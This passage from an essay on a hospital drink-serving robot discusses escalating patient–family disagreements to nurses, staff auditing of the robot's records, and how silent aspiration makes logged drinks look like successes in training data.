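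A patient might also understand the risk and still ask for ordinary tea, while their daughter insists on the thickened version. The robot should call the nurse rather than settle this by majority vote or by learning from whoever speaks most often. If the patient can make the decision, the clinical team can discuss it with them and change the instructions. Until then the robot would withhold the ordinary tea, which is paternalistic by Ghosh and colleagues' definition, but the patient would at least know why and could argue with a person.

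Later, staff would review every call, override and refusal, along with offers the robot skipped to avoid annoying someone and a random sample of drinks that seemed uneventful. They would also compare the robot's records with chest infections and weight loss over the following weeks, because neither would appear in a log of completed handovers.

Some patients don't cough when liquid enters the airway. The robot would record a finished drink, the patient might notice nothing, and an infection could appear days later with nothing to show which drink caused it. Training on the robot's records would then count that drink as a success. Only a clinical examination of the patient's swallowing could reveal the error, and a ward can't do one for every drink.
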